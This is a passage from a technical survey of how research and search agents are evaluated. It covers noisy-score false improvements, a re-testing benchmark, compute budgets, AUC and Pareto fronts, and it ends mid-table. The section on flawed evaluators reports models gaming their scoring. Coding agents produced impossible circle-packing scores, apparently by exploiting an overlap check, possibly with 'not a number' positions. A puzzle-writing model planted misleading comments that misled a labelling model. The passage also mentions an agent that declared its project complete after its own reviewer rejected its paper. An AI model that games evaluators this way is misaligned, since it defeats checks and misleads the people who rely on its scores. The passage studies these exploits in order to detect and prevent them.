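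When the agent accepted the best of eight candidates if it beat the incumbent, it accepted an average of 13 changes per run. Across 30 runs, 75 of about 390 accepted changes gave no improvement on the held-out data. Under the worst rule, a population search inspired by AlphaEvolve, 20.7 per cent of accepted changes gave no improvement. Increasing the evaluation set to 10,000 examples lowered the best-of-eight rule's count only from 75 to 71, but the final score overstated performance by 0.15 percentage points instead of 0.43.

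Their own method, REUSE, has two safeguards. The agent learns only whether the software accepted a change, not the score, so it has less information for tailoring later changes to the 2,000 examples. The software also accepts a change only if luck is a very unlikely explanation. It compares the two programs on the examples that exactly one of them gets right. If the new program is no better, it has at most a 50 per cent chance of winning each of these. An equally good program would win at least 30 out of 45 about 2 per cent of the time. Many scientists would accept that risk for a single comparison, but the agent makes hundreds. For an overall error limit of 5 per cent, REUSE sets the limit for each comparison in the first round at 0.16 per cent and tightens it as the number of possible search histories grows.

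REUSE accepted only 3.2 changes per run, and none of them were false. Yet its final program was no better than the best-of-eight rule's, with a true gain of 7.02 percentage points compared with 7.04. False improvements were common in this experiment, but most of them must have done little harm, and a few large real gains accounted for nearly all the progress. False improvements may matter more to an agent that reads its own record, because it can take an edit that scored well by chance as evidence of what works.

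*BRIDGE* (2026) reports similar rates on a different kind of problem. It proposes a stricter rule for accepting model updates and tests it on clinical data, where between 12.5 and 25.6 per cent of the updates that a naive rule accepted were false improvements. The stricter rule reduced this to at most 1.7 per cent.

Repeating only the doubtful results takes less compute than repeating all of them. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) first measure how much scores vary between training runs that differ only in random seed. If a candidate's gain falls within that range, their agents train it again with a second seed before making it the incumbent. Larger gains need no second run, so most of the budget still goes to new candidates.

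### Wellocate: explore or measure again?

An agent with a noisy evaluator has to decide how often to repeat a measurement. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) tested how language models make this decision. Their benchmark, Wellocate, simulates a laboratory campaign in which the researchers, but not the agent, know every candidate's true value.

A candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, which gives 160,000 candidates. The agent orders four measurements in each of 15 rounds, 60 in all. Each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 7.3 per cent of the true value, a figure that Karim and Keon derived from a real protein experiment. Only the top 7 per cent of candidates are *viable*. The software rejects an order for any other candidate and lets the agent replace it, but after three more rejections the agent loses that measurement slot. About 15 per cent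 of valid orders also fail at random. After the last round the agent nominates one candidate, and the agent's score is that candidate's true value.

The main tests use a generated landscape called the grid, in which each letter's contribution depends on the letter next to it. The best candidate is worth 8.76, and every campaign starts from one worth 6.87. Two other landscapes come from published measurements of the proteins GB1 and PhoQ. Karim and Keon scrambled the amino acid names in these two. With the real names, Opus 4.7 ordered the best measured GB1 variant in the first round in 11 of 20 campaigns, presumably from memory.

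They compared five models with three simple scripted rules:

- The *guessing rule* tries one-letter changes to its best candidate without knowing which are viable. On the grid, it also re-tests its best candidate once a round.
- The *informed rule* does the same but knows which candidates are viable, an advantage that the models don't have.
- The *model-guided rule* estimates from its own readings how much each letter adds at each position, and orders the new candidates with the best predictions. It re-tests one leading candidate per round and spends the last three rounds re-testing its top four.

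The *re-testing share* is the fraction of used measurements that went to a candidate the agent had already ordered. Karim and Keon also split the final shortfall into two parts. *Exploration loss* is the difference between the best candidate in the landscape and the best one the agent measured. *Selection loss* is the difference between the best one it measured and the one it nominated. These are the results on the grid:

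| | Re-testing share | Exploration loss | Selection loss | Value of final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |

The informed rule re-tested 23 per cent of the time and reached 8.00, and the model-guided rule re-tested 38 per cent of the time and reached 7.93. Every model finished below all three rules. Selection loss rises steadily as re-testing falls, as the theory predicts. But a model's re-testing share is a poor guide to the quality of its final pick. DeepSeek V3.1 re-tested almost constantly and still made the best final pick of the five models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro explored almost as well as the guessing rule but often nominated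 the wrong candidate.

Noise only partly explains the heavy re-testing. When Karim and Keon made every reading exact without telling the models, Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 still used between half and nearly all of their measurements on repeats. In a separate one-round test, they told the models that the readings were exact, and repeats still made up 24 to 56 per cent of the choices.

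To find the cause of the re-testing, the researchers gave these three models one of three aids at a time. The first was a ledger, which listed each candidate's number of readings, their average and its uncertainty. The second was a note on how the landscape works. Neither changed the re-testing share by more than five percentage points. The third, the Menu, listed ten untried candidates close to the agent's three best, ranked by a simple statistical model of the agent's readings. It cut the re-testing share by 18 points for Opus 4.7, 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31 for DeepSeek V3.1. The models seem to have repeated measurements largely because they had run out of new candidates to suggest.

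On the grid, the Menu helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 find better candidates, but they chose less well among them, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The benefit was much larger on GB1, where the Menu improved their final picks by more than three units. Without it, the two models had tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per campaign. Some of the improvement came from the statistical model that ranked the list, since it did part of the search for them.

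Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. In 78 per cent of its grid campaigns, it nominated a candidate it had measured only once. Karim and Keon replayed these campaigns and replaced the last round with re-tests of its top three candidates. This recovered only 23 per cent of the selection loss, because the model had dozens of candidates measured once, and four measurements could check very few of them. They conclude that an agent needs to confirm results throughout a campaign.

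The protein landscapes reward a different strategy:

| | GB1: re-testing | GB1: final pick | PhoQ: re-testing | PhoQ: final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 1.12 | 64% | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.83 |
| Opus 4.7 | 63% | 4.78 | 63% | 1.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 6.36 | 24% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 4.90 | 15% | 1.72 |
| Guessing rule | 1% | 6.09 | 1% | 2.05 |
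| Informed rule | 0% | 6.02 | 0% | 2.63 |
| Model-guided rule | 23% | 5.61 | 25% | 1.89 |

Here the best scripted rules hardly re-test. On the grid, the ten best candidates differ by at most 0.32 standard deviations of the noise, so a single reading often ranks them wrongly. The ten best span 2.95 standard deviations on GB1 and 6.80 on PhoQ, so one reading usually ranks them correctly. An agent should therefore decide what share of its tests to use for re-testing on each problem, based on how large the noise is relative to the differences between good candidates.

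GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the five models, made better picks on average than all three scripted rules on the protein GB1, and only the informed rule did better on the protein PhoQ. But its lead over the guessing rule is uncertain. It nominated the same candidate in 12 of its 30 GB1 campaigns, and when Karim and Keon allowed for that repetition, the data were also consistent with no lead. Even so, it clearly didn't have the older models' difficulty finding new candidates on GB1.

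The scripted rules are a useful comparison, but their re-test rate of 24 to 38 per cent is not a target, even on the grid. Karim and Keon trained a small neural network on similar generated landscapes. It re-tested only about 9 per cent of the time, matched the guessing rule on new landscapes, and beat all five language models when it replayed their grid campaigns. Karim and Keon also set the number of re-tests for the guessing and informed rules after seeing which number worked best on each landscape, while the language models had no such tuning.

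The agents in this study were deliberately minimal. In each round the model received the full history in one prompt and replied with its orders. It had no tools or other memory. Three of the models ran with reasoning turned off and the other two at their lowest setting. A coding agent could fit its own statistical model to the readings, or write a script to list untried candidates, which would provide much of what the Menu did. More reasoning alone was not enough, because with reasoning on, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash re-tested less (69 and 82 per cent) but made worse final picks. In the simulation, testing a new candidate also takes no more resources than repeating a test. A real laboratory has to make each new protein before testing it, so more re-testing might be sensible there.

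### How a search exploits a flawed evaluator

Random scoring errors favour some candidates by luck, but a flaw in the evaluator favours the same kind of candidate every time, so a search that builds on high scores moves towards that kind. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat. A candidate that happens to trigger the flaw gets a high score and becomes a parent, and its descendants inherit whatever triggered the flaw.

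*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (May 2026) reports that its search system, Vesper, used GPT-5.2-codex to write circle-packing programs, some of which received scores above 10,000,000,000. Such scores are impossible, because the score is the sum of the radii of 26 circles packed in a unit square. The circles don't overlap, so their total area, π × Σr², is at most 1. For any 26 numbers, (Σr)² is at most 26 × Σr², so the sum of the radii is at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. The best known packings score about 2.636.

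The paper doesn't explain how the programs obtained these scores, but a simple check for overlap could miss invalid answers. Suppose the evaluator rejects two circles if the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their radii. A program could return "not a number", a special value for undefined results, as the position of each centre. Any less-than comparison with that value is false, so the evaluator would find no overlap, however large the radii were.

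Vesper uses a second agent, running on the cheaper GPT-5.1-codex-mini, to detect such programs. After the evaluator scores a candidate, this reviewer reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. The software bars flagged candidates from becoming parents. In two set-ups, the reviewer flagged 8 and 17 per cent of the candidates that GPT-5.2-codex wrote. For the runs without a reviewer, the researchers discarded any score above 3. That limit catches absurd scores but would miss a flaw that added 0.001 to a believable one, so reading the code is worthwhile.

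The reviewer flagged none of the candidates that GPT-5.1-codex-mini wrote, and the paper concludes that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. The smaller model was reviewing its own work, so it might have missed exploits, but its unreviewed runs produced no impossible scores either. The evidence is thin, with only two models and two runs per set-up. The results also don't show that the exploits ruined the search, since GPT-5.2-codex's best valid score was 2.63599 with and without the reviewer.

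Language models that act as evaluators can also be misled by text in the candidates they assess. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 system called ACES, which tried to fill an archive with varied programming puzzles. One model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each required. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that described simple code as needing advanced skills, and the second model copied these descriptions into its labels. The archive filled up with puzzles that varied only in their labels. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the second model, so that it labelled each puzzle from the code alone.

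Autoresearch forbids the agent to edit the evaluator, and Gao and colleagues keep test labels and private grading files outside the agent's workspace. These measures prevent tampering and leaks. They don't help if the scoring rule itself is flawed, because a candidate can exploit the flaw while following the normal procedure.

### Revising the objective during the search

An evaluator can work as designed and still give high scores to useless candidates because its designers left out a requirement. A chemist who sees a list of high-scoring but unusable molecules adds the missing requirement and runs the search again. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) automates this step in a system called SAGA.

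SAGA has two loops. The inner loop is an ordinary search for candidates that score high on the current objectives. In the outer loop, one language-model agent examines the results for problems, another proposes new objectives or new weights for the old ones, and a third turns the proposals into scoring programs. The inner loop then runs again. Scientists can take part in both the analysis and the planning, comment only on the analysis, or leave the whole process to the software.

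In one task, SAGA designed antibiotics against the bacterium *E. coli*. Its initial objectives were high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, and it had to avoid the structures of known antibiotics. When the researchers ran the inner loop alone, with these objectives fixed, it found molecules with high predicted activity that scored poorly on drug-likeness, a standard measure of how closely a molecule's properties resemble those of existing drugs. In the full system, the analysing agent identified a trade-off between activity and drug-likeness, and found that many top molecules contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planning agent then added objectives for metabolic stability and drug-likeness, and a larger share of the next molecules passed the researchers' checks.

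Du and colleagues made that comparison on a fixed set of measures, so SAGA couldn't improve its result by changing the test. But drug-likeness was one of those measures and also became one of SAGA's objectives, and a search that optimises drug-likeness should beat one that ignores it on that measure. The result does show that the agents identified a missing requirement without being told what it was.

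The researchers also made and tested 28 of the molecules. Four stopped more than 80 per cent of bacterial growth at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with a substance that weakens the bacteria's outer membrane. Only one of the four showed minimal toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. In a second task, 3 of 24 designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) bound to their target, a protein involved in cancer. These results are useful starting points for drug development, but they are weaker evidence for revising objectives because the laboratory tests didn't include molecules from the fixed-objective search.

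Changing the objective makes scores harder to compare. If a system scores 0.70 on its first objective and 0.85 on its third, the candidates may have improved or the third objective may be easier. A system could also drop a requirement because it is hard to meet. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) argue in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* that writing a higher-level objective to judge the objectives only "pushes the same specification and gaming problem up one level".

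Their alternative is to keep many objectives and combine their rankings in a weighted vote. They used it to develop programs that solve large logic puzzles, and language models wrote 42 objectives over the course of the search. Each objective ranks all the candidates, and its ranking gets more weight if it agrees with the others and if the objective is recent. This limits the damage from one bad objective, but if most of them share the same mistake, the vote becomes what the researchers call "an echo chamber of redundant proxies". They therefore let another agent adjust the weights, which makes the scoring partly dependent on a single judge again.

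Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra compared objectives using a measure that the agents couldn't change: the largest puzzle size, in variables, at which a program solved more than half of 100 test puzzles within a set budget. All the searches started from a program that reached 453. Two runs with a fixed objective written by an expert reached 2,560 and 640. The voting system reached 1,810 in its original campaign and 1,280 in a further run, and it reached 905 without the agent that adjusts the weights. Searches with two badly chosen fixed objectives never improved on 453. Fixed objectives therefore produced both the best and the worst results, but with only one or two runs of each, the experiment can't establish which approach is better on average. It does show that a good objective written in advance can be enough.

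## Fixed budgets and the best-so-far curve

The best score found so far cannot fall as a search continues, so an agent that runs for longer has an advantage whatever its method. Akhbari notes that a gain from more search can be mistaken for a gain from better design. Running the same agents several times and keeping the best result raises the score. Researchers often ignore these effects when they publish results. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, found that a ShinkaEvolve run makes about 150 model calls while a ThetaEvolve run processes 204,800 candidates, and that researchers usually report only the best of an unstated number of runs.

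To compare agents fairly, researchers give them the same evaluation budget and compare the best candidate each has found by the time it runs out. The unit used to measure the budget can determine which agent wins.

### What each unit leaves out

Suppose two agents each take five minutes to test a candidate, but one thinks for ten minutes before each test and the other for one minute. If the budget is 20 evaluations, both agents test 20 candidates, and the slower agent's extra thinking time doesn't count against its budget. If the budget is five hours, the slower agent still tests 20 candidates, but the faster one tests 50.

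A crash also uses up a full evaluation but very little time. Suppose half of an agent's candidates crash after five seconds and the rest train for five minutes. A budget of 100 evaluations then allows only 50 complete tests, while a budget of 500 minutes allows 98, not counting the agent's thinking time.

| Unit | What it leaves uncounted | Which agents it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations or steps | The model's thinking, and the length of each test | Slow, careful proposers |
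| Model calls | The size of the model, and the length of prompts and replies | Large models with long prompts |
| GPU-hours for experiments | Time and money spent on the language model | Agents that plan at length before each experiment |
| Wall-clock time | The number of chips and the price of the model | Fast models, and agents that run tests in parallel |
| Tokens or money spent on the model | The evaluator's running time | Cheap models, and agents that run long tests |

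Benchmarks have adopted most of these units. *FML-bench* (2026) allows 100 steps per run. MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, allows 24 hours for everything from preparing the data to making the final predictions (*MARS*, 2026). *TasteVal* (2026) sets limits of 40 GPU-hours and 120 hours of wall-clock time. On some of its tasks, *AIM* (2026) allows 300 experiments or 6 hours, whichever runs out first.

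A time limit penalises long thinking, sometimes severely. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 36 optimisation tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. On the GPU programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time after fewer than ten actions in 9 of 12 attempts, and it scored zero overall. A limit on evaluations instead of time would not have restricted how long it could think.

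A budget counted in model calls does not account for model size. In the study by Xing and colleagues, larger models in the Qwen3 family outperformed smaller ones at an equal number of calls. The researchers also estimated the arithmetic operations in each call as 2 × (the model's active parameters) × (the tokens it has to process), excluding tokens whose processing the model could reuse from an earlier call. On one geometry problem, the curves for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters nearly coincided when compared by this estimate, so the larger models' lead there came almost entirely from using more computation per call.

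A dollar budget accounts for both the size of the model and the length of its replies, though a price cut can change a ranking without any change in the agents. In *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three search systems a dollar each to spend on the model GLM-5 in a signal-processing task. The dollar lasted for 53 iterations of AdaEvolve, 60 of CostAda (their own system) and 80 of EvoX. Within each run, the most expensive steps cost four to six times as much as the cheapest. A limit of 53 iterations would have stopped EvoX 27 iterations before its dollar ran out. The dollar doesn't cover the evaluator's running time, which matters little when candidates are quick to check but would leave out most of the cost if each candidate had to train a neural network.

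*RSIGym* (2026) avoids some of these gaps by counting data generation, training and evaluation against a single budget, so the agent has to decide how much of it to use for each. The agent can check how much is left at any time.

Fitting agents to a common budget can also mean altering them. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) gave four agents 12 hours per medical task. Two of them, AIDE and AI Scientist v2, normally stop after a set number of iterations. The researchers raised AIDE's limit and divided the 12 hours among AI Scientist v2's stages in proportion to the original quotas. These changes are sensible, but neither agent had been tuned for its new schedule.

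### Budgets that agents do not spend

Many agents stop well before they reach their budget limit. In AutoLab, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted an answer after very little exploration, which Xu and colleagues consider the main reason for their low scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68, and took a median of 57 steps per attempt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 0.50 and a median of 12 steps. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.5 used only half of its allotted time on average, while the other agents typically used all of theirs. Both agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again.

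Some newer models make better use of a longer time limit. *OWE-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 worked longer on every task tested when its limit was longer, but GLM-5.3 worked for the same number of hours whether it had eight or sixteen.

If an agent stops early, its final score measures what a user would get from it, but not how well it searches per hour. The scaffold also affects how much an agent spends. Xu and colleagues ran Kimi K2.6 on 25 tasks with two alternative scaffolds, one of which had a prompt that told the model to keep optimising and not to submit its first working answer. With that scaffold, the model averaged 0.64 and spent $2.05 per attempt, compared with 0.21 and $0.40 with the other. The time limits were the same, but the model spent about five times as much with one scaffold, so the comparison doesn't show which scaffold searches better for the same money.

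### AUC and the convergence ratio

A final score also hides how quickly an agent improved. Let rᵢ be the score of the i-th candidate. The best-so-far curve is

R(n) = the largest of r₁, r₂, …, rₙ

For a budget of N evaluations, the final score is R(N). The area under the curve, or AUC, is the average height of the curve:

AUC = (1/N) × [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)]

The *convergence ratio* is AUC divided by the final score. It is the average fraction of its final score that a run had already reached over the course of the budget. Here are four runs of five evaluations each:

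| Run | Best score so far | Final score | AUC | Convergence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

A and B end with the same score, but A had a good candidate from the second evaluation, so its AUC is much higher. C has a higher AUC than D (0.50 versus 0.42), although D ends with a far better candidate. C also has a perfect convergence ratio because it never found a better candidate than its first, so the ratio is informative only alongside the final score.

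Which measure to prefer depends on when the search might stop. AUC is the score you would have on average if the run stopped after a random number of evaluations. It is useful when each evaluation is an expensive laboratory experiment and the money could run out. If you will certainly spend the whole budget and only need the best candidate at the end, D is better than C.

AUC also depends on the budget's length. If C and D both continued without improving further, their AUCs would be equal after six evaluations, and D would lead from the seventh on.

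It depends on the scale of the scores too. AutoLab scores a program's speed as

½ × log(baseline time / new time) / log(baseline time / reference time)

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A program as fast as the human-written reference therefore scores 0.5. In one task, the baseline took about 750 milliseconds and the reference 100. On this scale, a cut from 750 to 375 milliseconds is worth 0.17, and so is a cut from 36 to 18. If the score were the number of milliseconds saved, the first cut would be worth about twenty times as much as the second, and a run that started quickly would look far more efficient. Such a change of scale can't alter which of two runs has the higher final score, but it can alter which has the higher AUC.

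Another option is to set a target score and count the evaluations an agent needs to reach it. Xing and colleagues set the target at 95 per cent of the best published result on one geometry problem. Greedy search needed 485 rounds before nine in ten of its resampled runs had reached the target, while the fastest method needed 92. This measure is easy to interpret, but it doesn't count progress beyond the target. Researchers could also choose a target that favours their own method.

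### Four strategies on twelve tasks

Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, argue that researchers should judge agents by area under the curve (AUC) as well as by final score. They call the best-so-far curve a Pareto frontier of reward against budget, although the term more often describes trade-offs among several objectives, such as a program's speed and memory use.

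A July 2026 study compared greedy, beam, tree and evolutionary search on 12 AutoLab tasks, which included speeding up an image blur and a regular-expression engine. Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote every candidate in a single reply, without tools. Each strategy had three runs per task, with 500 evaluations per run.

No strategy was most efficient on every task. Beam search often improved fastest at first and did best where early gains led to further gains, as on the image blur. Tree and evolutionary search often caught up with or overtook it later. Evolutionary search did best on tasks where many edits crashed the program, such as the regular-expression engine, because a population still holds working programs after a bad edit. On the easiest tasks, all four curves were close together.

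Part of beam search's quick start comes from the experiment's setup. Every strategy could keep up to 64 candidates in play. Beam search began with the baseline and wrote three variants of each candidate, so its first 120 evaluations covered four generations of edits (3 + 9 + 27 + 81). Greedy search ran as 64 separate chains, with only one or two attempts each by that point and about eight each by the end of the run. Autoresearch, Karpathy's version of greedy search, keeps a single chain and could have made 500 successive attempts with the same budget, so this result doesn't show how well it would do.

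The correlation between final score and convergence ratio was 0.40, so each accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in the other. Yang and Cao conclude that quality and efficiency are distinct. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because each data point is one strategy on one task, and the tasks differ a lot in difficulty. Their encryption task is a clearer example, because greedy search found the fastest program but beam search improved sooner and so had the higher AUC. With three runs per task, though, some strategies may have won by luck.

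#### Fluid search

Since the best strategy is hard to know in advance, Yang and Cao designed one that moves its budget around during the run. *Fluid search* keeps a set of greedy chains, each with its own incumbent, and gives the next evaluation to the idle chain with the highest value of

ρ + q + ½ × √(ln(n + 1) / (m + 1))

Here ρ is the fraction of the chain's last five evaluations that improved its incumbent, q is that incumbent's score divided by the best score in the whole run, n is the total number of evaluations so far, and m is the number this chain has used. The last term is a bonus for chains that have had few evaluations, similar to the one in UCT. A chain with no evaluations has a ρ of 0.5.

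After 200 evaluations, a chain that has used ten of them, improved in two of its last five and reached 90 per cent of the best score has a priority of 0.40 + 0.90 + 0.35 = 1.65. The chain that holds the best candidate, but has used 12 evaluations and not improved in the last five, has a priority of 0 + 1.00 + 0.32 = 1.32. The first chain goes ahead of it despite having a worse candidate. An untried chain that still holds the baseline has a priority of 0.50 + 0 + 1.15, or about 1.65, so new chains are still tried.

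Fluid search also borrows from the fixed strategies. It starts with 16 chains and expands to as many as 64 after 150 evaluations, which imitates beam search's quick start. When a chain stalls or keeps crashing, it usually restarts from an archive of good candidates, as an evolutionary search might. A chain can also use a few evaluations to try to repair a crashed program.

Yang and Cao divided each AUC by the best score that any run achieved on the task, then averaged over the 12 tasks. Fluid search scored 0.780, and beam search, the best fixed strategy, scored 0.718. Picking the best fixed strategy for each task in hindsight would have given 0.784, only 0.004 more than fluid search achieved without that hindsight. But Yang and Cao chose the extra mechanisms after seeing how the fixed strategies did on these same tasks, so fluid search may do less well on new ones.

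### Dividing a fixed number of model calls

Xing and colleagues studied a simpler form of the same decision. A greedy search with C model calls can run for T generations with N variants in each, so C = T × N. With 512 calls, one extreme is to write 512 variants of the starting program and keep the best, which is pure exploration. The other is to make 512 successive edits to a single program, which is close to pure exploitation. They tried many ways to split budgets of up to 512 calls on three geometry problems, with ten runs of each. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

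The best division depended on the problem. In circle packing, many divisions did about equally well, with some advantage for more generations. MinMaxDist asks for 16 points arranged so that the largest distance between any two is as small as possible relative to the smallest distance. There, a balance between the number of generations and the number of variants did best. The researchers summarised the results with the formula

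log(1 − V) = β₀ + a log T + b log N + c (log T)(log N)

where V is the average score, scaled so that 1 matches the best published solution. A clearly negative c means that generations and variants help most in combination, and for MinMaxDist c was −0.106 with the 8-billion-parameter model. For circle packing it was close to zero. A simpler formula that used only the total number of calls already explained about three quarters of the variation, so in these tests the size of the budget mattered more than its division.

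Their proposed explanation is that each problem has one family of good algorithms, and the model generates programs from this family more often for some problems than others. If it rarely generates them, the search has to try many variants to find one, and refining a program from the wrong family is wasted effort.

Even with the same division, some runs got stuck at low scores. Xing and colleagues therefore built BaSE, which keeps ten runs going and uses a bandit rule to decide which one gets the next call. They tested it on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. With Qwen3-8B and 512 calls, the best bandit rule averaged 0.874. A single greedy run with the same budget averaged 0.678, and ten runs given equal turns averaged 0.715.

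This suggests that choosing between runs helped on the Heilbronn problem, but the 0.874 has a standard error of 0.17. On MinMaxDist with the same model, picking a run at random at each step scored 0.970, slightly better than any of the bandit rules. Some of BaSE's benefit clearly comes from having ten chances at a good start. *From Search to Research* (2026), which had nine models search for signals in financial markets, also found that parallel search beat sequential search with the same number of iterations.

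BaSE counts every call as equal. CostAda, the system of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, also considers what each step cost. When a step improves the best score overall, the credit is roughly

gain / (1 + λ × ln(1 + cost))

where cost is relative to a standard step and λ is the fraction of the budget already spent. If two steps each gain 0.03, but one costs the standard amount and the other six times as much, halfway through the budget they earn credits of 0.022 and 0.015. Near the end, the credits are 0.018 and 0.010. CostAda gives more of its remaining budget to the lines of search with more credit, and explores less as the money runs out.

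The paper also proves that, in the worst case, a system that ignores how much of the budget each step uses can miss most of the possible gain. This can happen when every step in ten lines of search brings the same gain, but steps in one line use a tenth as much of the budget as steps in the others. With a large budget, the system's expected gain is then at most about a fifth of the best possible, because the scores don't distinguish that line from the others.

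CostAda was tested on eight problems with two models, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, with three runs of each combination. It had the best average final score in all 16 combinations, and in 13 of them it matched the stronger rival's final score for half the money or less. In one test, AUC and final score ranked two reduced versions of CostAda differently. On the Heilbronn problem with GLM-5, the full system had an AUC of 0.78, which fell to 0.47 when CostAda ignored the cost of steps and to 0.41 when it ignored the remaining budget. The version that ignored the remaining budget still finished with a better candidate than the version that ignored the cost of steps, because its weakness was early in the search. *PrimeScientist* (2026) similarly improved its overall results by adapting exploration to the remaining budget, although simpler rules did better on some tasks.

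### What one budget cannot show

A test at one budget can't establish what an agent would achieve with a larger one. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing data for AI self-improvement, gave Kimi K3 a limit of 45 minutes per task and then 180. The agent's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.54, and its best task group changed. It scored highest on automation tasks with the shorter limit (0.31, against 0.18 for scientific tasks) and on scientific tasks with the longer one (0.62, against 0.56 for automation tasks).

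The ranking of methods can also change during a run. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 worked for 12 hours on a program to play a dungeon game. It spent all the time revising the program under one method, and part of the time improving the scaffold under the other.

| | 2 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising the solution | 9.3 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
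| Improving the scaffold | 8.3 | 11.8 | 13.3 |

A two-hour test would have ranked them in the opposite order. With Claude Opus 4.8 on the same game, improving the scaffold was ahead at every checkpoint.

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* compares the ranking of runs partway through with their final ranking, for 12 combinations of model and problem. The rank correlation was between 0 and 0.47 after 10 per cent of the budget, and above 0.70 in 11 of the 12 combinations at the halfway point. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a run that makes no progress in the second half has the same best score at both points. Still, early scores were useful for deciding which runs to drop. The paper also tests starting 12 runs with different search strategies and cutting them to five, then two, then one, at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of a full run. This uses the same total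 budget as five full runs. The average score was 85.8 per cent, compared with 84.4 for five full runs of the simple baseline and 84.5 for five full runs with different strategies.

If the search strategy ignores the budget, one long run also gives the result at every smaller budget, so R(250) can be read from the curve of a 500-evaluation run. But an agent that knows its deadline may behave differently from the start. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro different time limits on MLE-bench with almost identical prompts. After the same number of hours, its scores varied considerably with its time limit. They infer that the agent adjusts how much it explores to suit the deadline.

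*OWE-Bench* found no such effect on two engineering tasks. Runs with half the time scored about the same as full-length runs had at their halfway point (difference −0.010, uncertainty range −0.040 to 0.020). The researchers chose that comparison after seeing the data, and the two studies used different models and tasks. It isn't clear how general either result is, so it is safer to run each budget separately.

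How an agent learns about its remaining time also affects its results. In the MLE-bench study, Brilliantov and colleagues gave GLM 5.2 a full day per task and a tool for checking the time and the hardware. It won medals in 59 per cent of its runs. The rate fell to 51 per cent when they removed both that tool and the tools for running jobs in the background, although removing only the background tools did no harm. Automatic reminders at four points in the run also lowered the rate, to 49 per cent, perhaps because they distracted the agent.

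Comparisons with people also need more than one budget. A model can submit its first candidate within minutes, while a person may still be reading the code. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that the nonprofit evaluator METR published in 2024, therefore recorded scores over time. According to Yang and Cao, RE-Bench used these curves to compare agents with human experts at fixed checkpoints and did not treat the whole curve as an objective.

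AutoLab's comparison with people is simpler because its human-written reference provides only a single score to beat, with no record of how a person's work improved over time. METR (2026) has since proposed the *expenditure horizon*, a measure that summarises an agent's ability on an optimisation problem and can be applied to older benchmarks, including RE-Bench.

*TasteVal*, from October 2026, compares AI systems with human experts on how well they choose experiments. One agent decides what to test and interprets the results. It has 40 GPU-hours and can check at any time how many are left. A separate coding agent writes and runs the experiments, so the first agent's score depends more on which experiments it spends them on.

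## Pareto fronts and hypervolume

A best-so-far curve needs one score per candidate, but in many problems each candidate has several. A new antibiotic, for example, must kill bacteria without harming the patient, and a change that makes a molecule more potent may also make it more toxic. If the most potent molecule found so far is not the safest, the search has no single best candidate.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

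Suppose an evaluator scores each molecule from 0 to 1 for potency and from 0 to 1 for safety, and higher is better on both. One molecule *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. With m objectives, all maximised, a dominates b if

aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i from 1 to m, and aⱼ > bⱼ for at least one j

If lower values are better on an objective, as with toxicity, researchers multiply it by −1 first. The *Pareto front* of a set contains every candidate that no other candidate in the set dominates. Here are four molecules:

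| Molecule | Potency | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 |
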